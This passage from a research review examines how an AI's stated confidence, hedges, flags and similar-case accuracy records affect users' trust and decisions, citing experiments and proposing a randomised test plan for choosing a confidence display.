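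Average trust on a seven-point scale was about 4.95 without reliability information, 4.7 with the general figure, and 4.8 with both the general figure and the highlighting. Kellij and Kerstholt conclude that uncertainty information had no significant effect on trust. The information also didn't change what people said they would do, such as sending a team into the building.

This null result is uncertain. For trust alone, the paper reports a p-value of 0.072, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.04. The group with only the general figure also trusted the chatbot significantly less than the group with no information (p = 0.026). Many participants seem to have missed the information. Only about half of those given only the general figure remembered receiving any reliability information, compared with 62% of those who also saw the highlighting. The true effect could be zero or a small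 drop, and the data don't suggest a rise.

A more forceful warning had a clearer effect. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) recruited 500 US adults for *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a preregistered study of AI health information. Everyone read the same five conversations with a chatbot, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness. The comparison group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of the screen. The other participants first read cards describing risks of language models, with examples of inappropriate answers. They rated each card's importance and wrote down their reflections.

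People who had seen the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 in the comparison group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. That is nearly three times the effect of high versus low confidence on perceived accuracy in Warren and colleagues' experiment, though the measures differ. The cards required much more attention than a label under an answer. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models produce such errors had no significant additional effect.

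Lower trust didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Their confidence averaged 3.85 after the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhou and colleagues had predicted an increase. They did not test whether people could tell good answers from bad ones, so the study can't show whether the extra distrust was useful.

The warning cards changed which tasks people would bring to a chatbot. Preference for AI over traditional web search fell for medical questions and for help with living with a health condition, but not for emotional companionship. The effects also depended on what people already knew. Among participants who did well on a two-question test about language models, those who saw the cards were more confident about when to rely on AI than those who didn't. Participants who knew less lost more trust but became no more confident about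 when to use AI.

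## When lower stated confidence raises trust

In a single encounter, people mostly trust an AI less, or no differently, when it states low confidence. Some studies suggest, however, that an AI can earn more trust by stating less confidence. Testing this means comparing the same answers given with more and less confidence, because otherwise people may be reacting to better answers.

The claim has three versions:

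```
moderation:   trust(moderate confidence) > trust(high confidence)
honesty:      perceived honesty(doubt) > perceived honesty(certainty)
protection:   trust after an error(low confidence)
              > trust after an error(high confidence)
```

The moderation version predicts that trust peaks at a middle level of confidence, so lowering confidence past that point would reduce trust. The honesty version is about how honest the AI seems, and a user can think an AI is honest without relying on it. The protection version applies only once users find out that an answer was wrong.

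### Moderate and high confidence

The most direct support for moderation comes from Xu, Song and Lee, who had 156 people play Codenames with simulated help from a language model. In this game, a one-word clue points to several words on a board, and a player has to work out which ones. The AI expressed low, medium or high uncertainty, in phrases such as "I'm sure that" and "It could be". Trust, satisfaction and performance were all highest with medium uncertainty, however accurate the AI was. The researchers don't give the size of the differences in their project summary.

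If expressing medium uncertainty earns the most trust at every level of accuracy, people may be responding partly to a style they like. A company could then gain trust by softening its AI's wording without improving the AI. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty but put accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

Codenames may also favour moderate confidence, because a clue rarely has one certain reading and "I'm sure" can sound exaggerated even when the guess is right. Results may differ for questions with definite answers. In a study of language models' explanations described by UC Irvine (2025), people's confidence in an answer's accuracy rose with each step from low to medium to high stated confidence. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate. Because hedges add words,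 comparisons of confidence levels need answers of similar length.

The word "medium" can also mislead, because studies use it for different things. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, it meant a plain statement with no hedge. Beliefs changed most after detailed answers with medium confidence, and a detailed answer cited at least two sources. This result doesn't show that people prefer an AI that admits doubt, and it concerns belief rather than trust.

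Lower stated confidence is therefore most likely to raise trust when the question has no certain answer, high confidence would sound exaggerated, and the less confident reply still gives a specific answer.

### Doubt as a sign of honesty

*How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes an experiment by three master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark. Their 24 participants answered 20 yes-or-no questions on music, health, geography and physics with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot expressed either certainty or uncertainty and called itself either "I" or "the system", and every participant saw all four combinations. Participants could also look at Google's top search result. On each question, both the chatbot and the search result had a 50% chance of being wrong.

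Certainty made the chatbot seem more competent. On a five-point scale, participants rated its competence at 3.40 in both styles that expressed certainty and 2.75 when it expressed doubt as "I". They also chose Google over the chatbot as their main source more often when it expressed doubt as "I" than when it expressed certainty as the "system".

Participants rated the chatbot's integrity, which covers honesty, at 3.52 when it expressed doubt as "I" and 3.03 when it did so as "the system". This was the only significant difference in integrity between the styles, so we can't conclude that doubt seemed more honest than certainty. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

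The interviews support the honesty version. Some participants found the chatbot that expressed doubt more honest, human or humble, and one said its uncertainty made them trust its answers more. Another called it "actually honest" about its shortcomings but said they still preferred Google because Google never says "I'm not sure".

Other participants disliked any expression of doubt. One complained that "either you know it or you don't know it", and two said that early hesitation had broken their trust. Too much certainty also put some people off, especially when the chatbot gave nothing to support it. One person lost trust both when the chatbot became very hesitant and when it was too assertive.

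A larger experiment by Kim and colleagues offers little support for the idea that lower stated confidence raises trust by making the AI seem honest. The first-person hedges they tested barely changed people's belief that the AI was trustworthy. However, one person Warren and colleagues interviewed saw low confidence as openness, a way for the chatbot to say "we want to let you at least know we're trying".

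Expressing doubt can make an AI seem more honest to some users but less competent to many. Whether trust scores rise or fall may therefore depend on how many of the questionnaire's questions are about honesty and how many are about ability. A combined score alone can hide these opposing effects.

### Humble scientists

People trust humble experts more in some circumstances. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, ran five preregistered studies with 2,034 people. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's knowledge has limits and that one may be wrong. In the first study, people who saw scientists as humbler also found them more trustworthy. In the next three, presenting a particular scientist as humble raised trust in that scientist. It also made people more willing to follow the scientist's recommendations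 in one study and to look for more information in another. The scientist's gender, race or ethnicity made no difference to these effects.

The fifth study tested ways for scientists to convey humility themselves, and the results were much weaker. According to Cosmos' *Want to be a trusted scientist?*, the methods included giving credit to graduate students and talking about the limits of the results. They made the scientist seem humbler but not much more trustworthy, and two of them lowered trust in the research. Stressing the limits of a study's methods or results may therefore improve people's opinion of the scientist while reducing their trust in the finding.

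The fifth study more closely resembles stated confidence. An agent that states 60% confidence in its patch is describing the likely quality of one piece of work, much as a scientist does when discussing the limits of a result, rather than showing a humble character. If people respond to the agent as they did to the scientists, they might trust the patch less without thinking any worse of the agent.

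There are further reasons to doubt that the benefit of humility carries over to AI. Humble words from a scientist suggest how that person will behave later, for instance that they will listen to critics and correct mistakes. The same words from a model may reflect only its training or an instruction in the prompt, so a user may be wrong to read them as a sign of character. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people's expressions of doubt depend on their knowledge, speaking habits and social position, while a model's depend on the conversation, biases in its data and how developers aligned it.

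Some researchers argue that people treat computers as social actors and apply the rules of human conversation to them. The Aalborg result fits this idea, since doubt seemed more honest when worded with "I" than with "system". But the same rules can also make an AI that expresses doubt seem less capable, because people who lack confidence may seem to lack ability.

### Trust after a confident mistake

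The protection version has better experimental support, beginning with a betting game. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues showed each participant 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence percentage. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result.

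The AI was simulated. It normally answered 70% of questions correctly, with 45% to 85% confidence when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. One group saw only this pattern. Two other groups saw a different pattern on questions 11 to 15, after which the AI returned to normal. On those five questions, one group saw only wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence, and the other saw only right answers with 10% to 40% confidence.

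The group that saw five confident mistakes kept betting less afterwards, about 5 cents per question compared with 7 cents in the group that saw only normal answers, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Five hesitant right answers also lowered bets, but by less.

The team then varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
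| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

After five confident mistakes, people's bets still hadn't recovered by the last third of the game, despite a long run of normal answers. A single mistake had no significant effect on the change in bets. When the confident mistakes were all in maths or all in trivia, trust, as measured by bets, fell most for that subject but also fell for the other.

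The game lasted less than seven minutes on average, so the slow recovery was measured over a few dozen questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction.

The bets also measure how much people trusted the AI's stated confidence, since they were betting on their own judgement of whether the AI was right and had almost no other clue. This explains why hesitant right answers did harm too. They reduced users' later winnings nearly as much as confident mistakes did. People who had seen hesitant right answers went on to win 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for those who had seen confident mistakes and 5.2 cents for those who had seen only normal answers.

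The comparison between the two disrupted groups doesn't isolate the effect of low stated confidence, since one group saw five wrong answers and the other saw five right ones. The undisrupted group is more informative. At 70% accuracy, its members saw about 18 wrong answers, all with fairly low confidence, yet their bets rose as the game went on, which suggests that errors needn't destroy trust when stated confidence is low.

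That result depended on an AI whose stated confidence was unusually informative. Its confidence ranges for right and wrong answers barely overlapped, which works out to an AUROC of 0.96, while the best figure in Kaddour and colleagues' coding experiment was 0.64. The simulated AI's confidence averaged about 57%, below its accuracy of 70%, but people still learned to use it. They seem to have cared more about whether its confidence separated right from wrong answers than about whether its average confidence matched its accuracy.

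### The same error with high and low confidence

Warren and colleagues' experiment allows a fairer comparison, because it assigned confidence at random to both right and wrong answers. Participants' trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale after they learned an answer was right, and fell by 1.42 after they learned it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when confidence was high and by 0.41 when it was low.

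The paper emphasises that high confidence on a wrong answer reduced trust more than low confidence on a right one. This is hardly surprising, since people generally gained trust when the answer turned out to be right. Testing whether low confidence protects trust after a wrong answer requires comparing wrong answers given with high and low confidence. If the groups were about equal in size, the test statistics imply that trust fell roughly 0.2 points further after a wrong answer when confidence was high. Low confidence therefore reduced the loss of trust, but most of the loss remained.

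Even this small benefit may not mean that people ended up trusting the chatbot more when it stated low confidence. Warren and colleagues compare the change in trust for high and low confidence, not the final level. People also initially rated high-confidence answers about 0.15 points higher for accuracy. If initial trust differed by a similar amount, much of the larger fall in trust for high confidence would only cancel that initial difference.

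The interviews suggest why confident mistakes might do more harm in real use. Participants thought low confidence would prepare them for an error, and they found low confidence on a right answer confusing but acceptable. One said a confident mistake would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. Participants were reacting to imagined events, though, and people often keep using products that have annoyed them. Each person in the experiment saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show whether anger builds up over repeated confident mistakes.

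### When users notice underconfidence

Stated confidence can also be too low. Li, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 252 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

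To help half the participants judge the AI's confidence, the team told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice tasks. The other half practised without this help, and nobody got feedback on the 30 main tasks. Each cell below gives the result without help, then with it.

| AI's average confidence | Trust in the AI's overall ability | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
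| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 4.93 / 4.28 | 40% / 45% | 6.5 / 7.0 points |
| 70% | 5.19 / 4.91 | 57% / 59% | 11.9 / 12.5 points |
| 80% | 5.22 / 4.21 | 70% / 46% | 7.2 / 8.0 points |

Among people who got help, trust was 0.7 points higher when the AI stated 70% confidence than when it stated 80%, although the AI was equally accurate in both cases. This is the clearest case of lower stated confidence raising trust. Trust was highest at 70%, where the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, and was 0.6 points lower at 60%.

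Without help, trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Two thirds of those with the underconfident AI thought its confidence was about right, but they still followed its advice less often and gained about half as much accuracy as people with the well-calibrated AI. Underconfidence harmed decisions whether or not people noticed it. When most people did notice, they also lost trust in the AI's ability at the task, although that ability was the same in every group.

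(The paper also gives a "disuse rate" for good advice that people rejected. Its figures of 73% to 83% are too high to fit the switching rates, so the switching rates and accuracy gains are safer evidence.)

Telling people that an AI is overconfident or underconfident is a criticism of it, and that criticism alone may have caused some of the loss of trust. In a real product, users would more often discover the mismatch between confidence and accuracy through their own experience, which could take much longer.

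The underconfident AI in this experiment did worse than the one in the betting game, which understated its accuracy by even more. Discrimination may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' AI varied its confidence only with the difficulty of three sets of photos, which gives an AUROC of about 0.61 if its ratings carried no other information. Nearly every answer had a modest rating, so users had little help in choosing which suggestions to follow. The two experiments also differed in tasks and feedback, so only a direct test could confirm this explanation.

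Li and colleagues write that companies could adjust an AI's stated confidence to influence users. A company might mean well, for instance if it wants people to follow good advice more often. But the change could also lead people into choices that harm them, particularly if the company has a stake in the decision.

### Whether a falling average would raise trust

None of these experiments followed users of a deployed agent whose average self-rating fell. Users rarely see an average, only the rating on their current task. A drop from 84% to 75% on one task is probably too small to notice, given how little people's judgements changed between 85% and 30% in Warren and colleagues' experiment. If a dashboard shows the average, users might think a fall means the agent has got worse.

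The conditions for each version are fairly specific:

| Version | When it is most likely to hold | Whether a falling average meets the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderation | High confidence sounds exaggerated, and the lower level still commits to an answer | Only if users see fewer claims of near-certainty |
| Honesty | The AI expresses doubt in its own voice without seeming much less competent | Not by itself, since a lower number isn't an admission of doubt |
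| Protection | Users learn the outcomes, and the work that failed had lower ratings than the work that succeeded | Only if ratings fell mainly on work that failed |

An agent's average rating can fall for several reasons, and these affect users differently. The agent in the earlier example rates easy tasks at 90% and hard ones at 60%. Its average rating is 84% at launch and falls to 75% in each of the other rows.

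| Situation | Failures per 200 tasks | Ratings on the failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At launch | 48 | 24 at 90%, 24 at 60% |
| Half the tasks are now hard | 75 | 15 at 90%, 60 at 60% |
| Every rating drops by nine points | 48 | 24 at 81%, 24 at 51% |
| Only the ratings on failures drop | 48 | 24 at 52.5%, 24 at 22.5% |

When the work gets harder, users see fewer confident failures but many more failures overall. Trust would probably fall, since correctness affected it far more than confidence did in Warren and colleagues' experiment. When every confidence rating drops by nine points, half the failures still have a rating above 80%, so users get little extra warning.

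Only the last row offers the kind of protection that the betting game suggests. The agent would have to recognise its failures before anyone pointed them out, and the agents in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks did this poorly. A company that hopes lower average confidence will earn trust can use its own records to compare how far ratings fell on work that later failed and on work that later succeeded.

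## Choosing how to show confidence and testing its effect

A company that shows confidence ratings has to decide whether they are meant to build trust or encourage appropriate reliance, because these aims can favour different designs. The best display for trust is the one that leads users to rate the AI most highly, while the best for appropriate reliance is the one that leads them to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

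### Trust or better decisions

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Users accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. When they reject an answer, they work out their own, which may match the AI's and is right half the time. They make 63 correct decisions by accepting right answers and 6.5 more from the 13 answers they reject, for a total of 69.5.

The company could add the same hedge to every answer, which lowers the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by ten percentage points each. It could instead add a signal that cuts acceptance of wrong answers to 40% and does not change acceptance of right ones.

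| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 87 | 69.5 |
| Hedge on every answer | 56 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 77 | 67.5 |
| Signal on wrong answers | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 75 | 75.5 |

Users accept almost the same number of answers with the hedge as with the signal, but they make eight more correct decisions with the signal. A company that tracked only trust, or only how often users accept answers, could easily miss the difference.

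If h is the chance that users are right when they work alone, then

```
change in correct decisions = h × (extra wrong answers rejected)
                              − (1 − h) × (extra right answers rejected)
```

The hedge gives 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −2 correct decisions, and the signal gives 0.5 × 12 = 6. A hedge that lowers the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers equally helps only if users are more accurate than the AI. If user accuracy (h) were 80%, the same hedge would gain one correct decision. As AI systems improve, fewer users will be more accurate than the AI.

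With no signal, these users do slightly worse than they would by accepting everything, which would give 70 correct decisions. This is a common result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect.

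Users can also give better ratings to the wrong display. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. The 400 US participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with the advice. One group saw plain advice, the second also saw a reminder to verify it, and the third saw the advice with low-probability tokens highlighted in red. The fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table covers logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

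| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting words and leaving the answer unstated worked much like the blanket hedge. People seemed to follow less of both the right and the wrong advice, though the drop for right advice wasn't significant. The reminder did better, with a ratio of the first column to the second of 1.62, compared with 1.17 for plain advice (p = 0.04). But Bo and colleagues made a dozen comparisons of this kind, so that difference could easily be luck. Like any general warning, the reminder couldn't show people which answers were wrong, and it didn't significantly improve the ratio for the bean estimates.

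Participants rated the advice as less helpful with all three additions. A company that chose its display by those ratings would keep the plain advice, even though people followed wrong answers most often with it. It is therefore safer to choose the display that improves decisions, and to monitor trust.

### How much a good signal can help

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

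On eight puzzles, the AI's suggestion was either right and labelled high confidence or wrong and labelled low confidence. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the suggestions. On seven other puzzles, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The remaining five suggestions were labelled medium confidence.

Participants also rated how useful each suggestion was on a four-point scale. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87. The gap was smaller between suggestions with matching labels, which averaged 2.21, and those with mismatched labels, which averaged 2.09. These ratings therefore depended much more on how confident the AI sounded than on whether its confidence was justified.

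The matching labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", also separated right suggestions from wrong ones perfectly, while the mismatched labels ranked them exactly backwards. The 18-point difference is therefore between the best possible discrimination and the worst. A company can't expect a gain of that size from correcting an overconfident model's ratings, because the usual correction leaves their order unchanged. The city-photo experiment by Li and colleagues is a closer test of calibration alone, and the well-calibrated AI's advantage in it was about five points.

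Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle had the same suggestion and label for everyone. If the puzzles with mismatched labels were harder for other reasons, that would explain part of the difference.

### No rating, or a phrase

Without a confidence rating, users judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, then estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence, based on token probabilities, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so they missed most of the information in the models' confidence.

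In the study behind UC Irvine's report, longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the cases in which the phrase matched that confidence. Readers' estimates in those cases were better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than their estimates with the models' ordinary explanations.

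Few of them knew the subjects, however, so their own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. In the formula above, h was too low for rejecting the model's answer to improve accuracy. For such users, a phrase like "I'm not sure" should come with a next step, such as a source to open or a specialist to ask.

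### A number

Showing users an uncorrected confidence score can do harm. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had people answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and then revise their answers. Some saw only an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, while others also saw the model's confidence in it. All three models were overconfident on these questions.

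Seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, and adding the confidence rating didn't significantly change that gain. But people's overconfidence in their final answers, which started at about 4 points, rose by 7.6 points with the rating and 4.2 without it. A company that hasn't yet compared its ratings with observed accuracy should therefore leave them out.

Confidence scores from different systems may also not be comparable. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. On one question, one agent suggested carbon with 93% confidence and another suggested the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87%. When teams relied on confidence scores to revise an answer, they were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge. The 52.3% figure is based on few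 decisions because teams rarely relied on the scores.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared bare probabilities with explanations written by a language model. Groups of 20 students worked on ten visual puzzles or ten logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, with an AI that answered six of the ten correctly.

| Task and display | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
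| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities recovered from the AI's errors in 30 of 80 decisions, more than twice as often as people who read explanations (13 of 80). These counts are small, and the differences among the four AI displays tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The two groups may also have faced different kinds of mistakes, because the explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from an image model called DCNet.

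On the logic questions, where one model produced both displays, explanations did far better than numbers. People beat the AI's own 60% accuracy only when they saw explanations. Cohen and colleagues note that the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the numbers may have failed because they didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well, not because people can't use numbers. Readers can also check a written argument about a logic question line by line, which is harder with a verbal description of a visual pattern.

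### A record of similar cases

Another option is to show how often the AI has been right on similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 US adults. In each of 40 rounds, participants judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $80,000, then learned whether they were right. The AI, a conventional prediction program, was right 80% of the time.

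The team produced the record by training a second program on the AI's successes and mistakes. This program grouped people by characteristics such as age and education, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, for example "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

| Display | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
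| Answer and a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the groups shown the confidence score or the similar-case record made significantly better decisions than people without AI. The difference between these two groups was small, and they were the only ones to beat the AI's own accuracy of 80%.

Both displays made people more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a high figure. The team chose the cases so that half of the AI's wrong answers had a misleadingly high figure. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw the record had about twice the odds of accepting a right answer. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer fell by almost half when the figure was low but rose 1.9-fold when it was high. The confidence score raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer with a high figure 2.8-fold, though the two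 displays didn't differ significantly in this respect.

A later account of the experiment, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), describes the record as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results suggest at most that the record did less harm than the confidence score in those cases, since both displays made people more likely to accept a confident mistake.

A record does have one practical advantage over a percentage. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took "85% confident" to mean that 85% of the answer was right. A count leaves less room for that misunderstanding:

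```
Of the last 40 changes like this one, 26 passed review.
```

The count also shows how much evidence there is for the rate. With 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be 15 points higher or lower. The company has to decide which cases are similar before it looks at the outcomes, and it needs enough reviewed cases of each type. For a new kind of task, it should state in the display that it has no record yet.

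A company with several hundred reviewed cases could start by testing a record of the model's accuracy on similar cases against a corrected confidence number. An explanation is also worth testing if users can check the reasoning themselves. In a conversation, a phrase expressing confidence works well if the model uses it only at a level of confidence the company has checked. A company without reviewed cases should not show a confidence rating.

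### Every answer or only doubtful ones

A confidence rating on every answer gives users a lot to read, and most will probably stop looking at the ratings. Flagging only doubtful answers gives them less to read, but the company then has to choose a confidence threshold for flagging.

As a starting point, the flag should appear when corrected confidence is below h, the users' accuracy on their own. If users are right half the time on their own, they do better to set aside an answer with a 40% chance of being right and to accept one with a 60% chance. Where users can check an answer against a reliable source, h is much higher and more answers deserve a flag, until the time spent checking outweighs the harm from the errors it prevents.

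A flag that seems accurate can still make decisions worse. In the example with 70 right and 30 wrong answers, a flag on 60% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones would mark 18 wrong answers and 21 right ones. If users were equally likely to reject a flagged answer whether it was right or wrong, they would make slightly fewer correct decisions than without the flag. If the AI were right 90 times out of 100, the same flag would mark 6 wrong answers and 27 right ones.

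Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate answers to their visual puzzles might have been under a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule would have given 69.5% accuracy, compared with the 60.5% that participants achieved when they saw all the probabilities. The whole gain came from accepting the AI's right answers more often (95.0% instead of 75.8%). When the AI was wrong, the final answer would have been right less often (31.2% instead of 37.5%). No participant used such a system, so the result is only a reason to test one.

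Users may also assume that an answer without a flag is safe. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with unhedged answers slightly more often when other answers had impersonal hedges than when no answers had hedges. That difference could be due to chance, but a test should still measure how often users accept wrong answers that have no flag.

### A test plan

The company should randomly assign users to groups, called arms, that differ only in the display.

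| Arm | What users see | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | The task only | Users' own accuracy, h |
| Answer only | The AI's answer | The starting point |
| Random flags | Flags on randomly chosen answers | The effect of general caution |
| Real flags | The same number of flags, on the answers with the lowest confidence | The value of the signal |
| Record | The AI's success rate on similar cases | The effect of a different format |

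The random flags are important because any warning may make people more careful. If flags based on confidence ratings do no better than random ones, the ratings aren't helping users find the errors.

The test should use real answers from the AI, with the ratings it gave at the time, and reviewers should mark the answers before the test begins. Each user should get the tasks in a different random order. The AI was wrong on 40% to 50% of questions in the experiments by Fregosi, Cohen and Bo and their colleagues, which makes caution look more useful than it would be with a better system. A company can include extra wrong answers to measure reactions to them more precisely, then weight the results by the AI's real accuracy, a:

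```
accuracy in real use = a × (users' accuracy when the AI is right)
                       + (1 − a) × (users' accuracy when the AI is wrong)
```

People who see many errors may become suspicious of everything, so at least some users in each arm should see errors at the normal rate.

To measure reliance, the company should record whether users accept, check or reject each answer, how long they take and whether their final decision is right. It should report acceptance rates separately for right answers, wrong answers and wrong answers given with high confidence. Bo and colleagues asked people to answer before seeing the advice, which makes it easy to measure how often they change their minds. But answering first makes people think harder than many would in normal use, so the no-AI arm is a better way to measure h.

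Researchers need to measure trust as well as people's decisions, because neither measure can replace the other. The trust questionnaire should ask separately about the AI's ability and its honesty. In the income experiment, the displays changed people's decisions but had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted the AI. In a visual puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations raised people's confidence in their answers from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

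To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 70%, the test also needs about 290 decisions on wrong answers in each arm, if the decisions are independent. One person's decisions are usually correlated, which raises the number needed. If each person judges 12 wrong answers and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, each arm needs about 610 decisions, or 51 people. Cohen and colleagues had 80 decisions on wrong answers per group.

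One session isn't enough to test how showing confidence affects users, because people learn from experience. When two AI agents disagreed and one was right, the quiz teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournaments and 75.0% by the end. The questions changed between rounds, which may explain some of the improvement. Other effects may fade, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time.

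The test should therefore run over several weeks and compare the arms again in the final sessions. Users should find out whether answers were correct as they would in the real product. If bugs in an agent's code normally take a month to appear, for example, immediate feedback after every answer would exaggerate how much users learn. The company should also record what users do after a confident mistake, since such mistakes can reduce trust for a long time.

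The company should write down how it will choose before it sees any results. One reasonable rule is to adopt the display that leads to the most correct decisions for the time users spend, unless it makes them accept more wrong answers stated with high confidence. If trust falls while decisions improve, the company should still adopt the display, but check whether people stop using the product. If trust rises but decisions don't improve, it should keep the old display. After launch, it can leave a small random group of users on the answer-only version to check whether the benefit lasts when the model changes.
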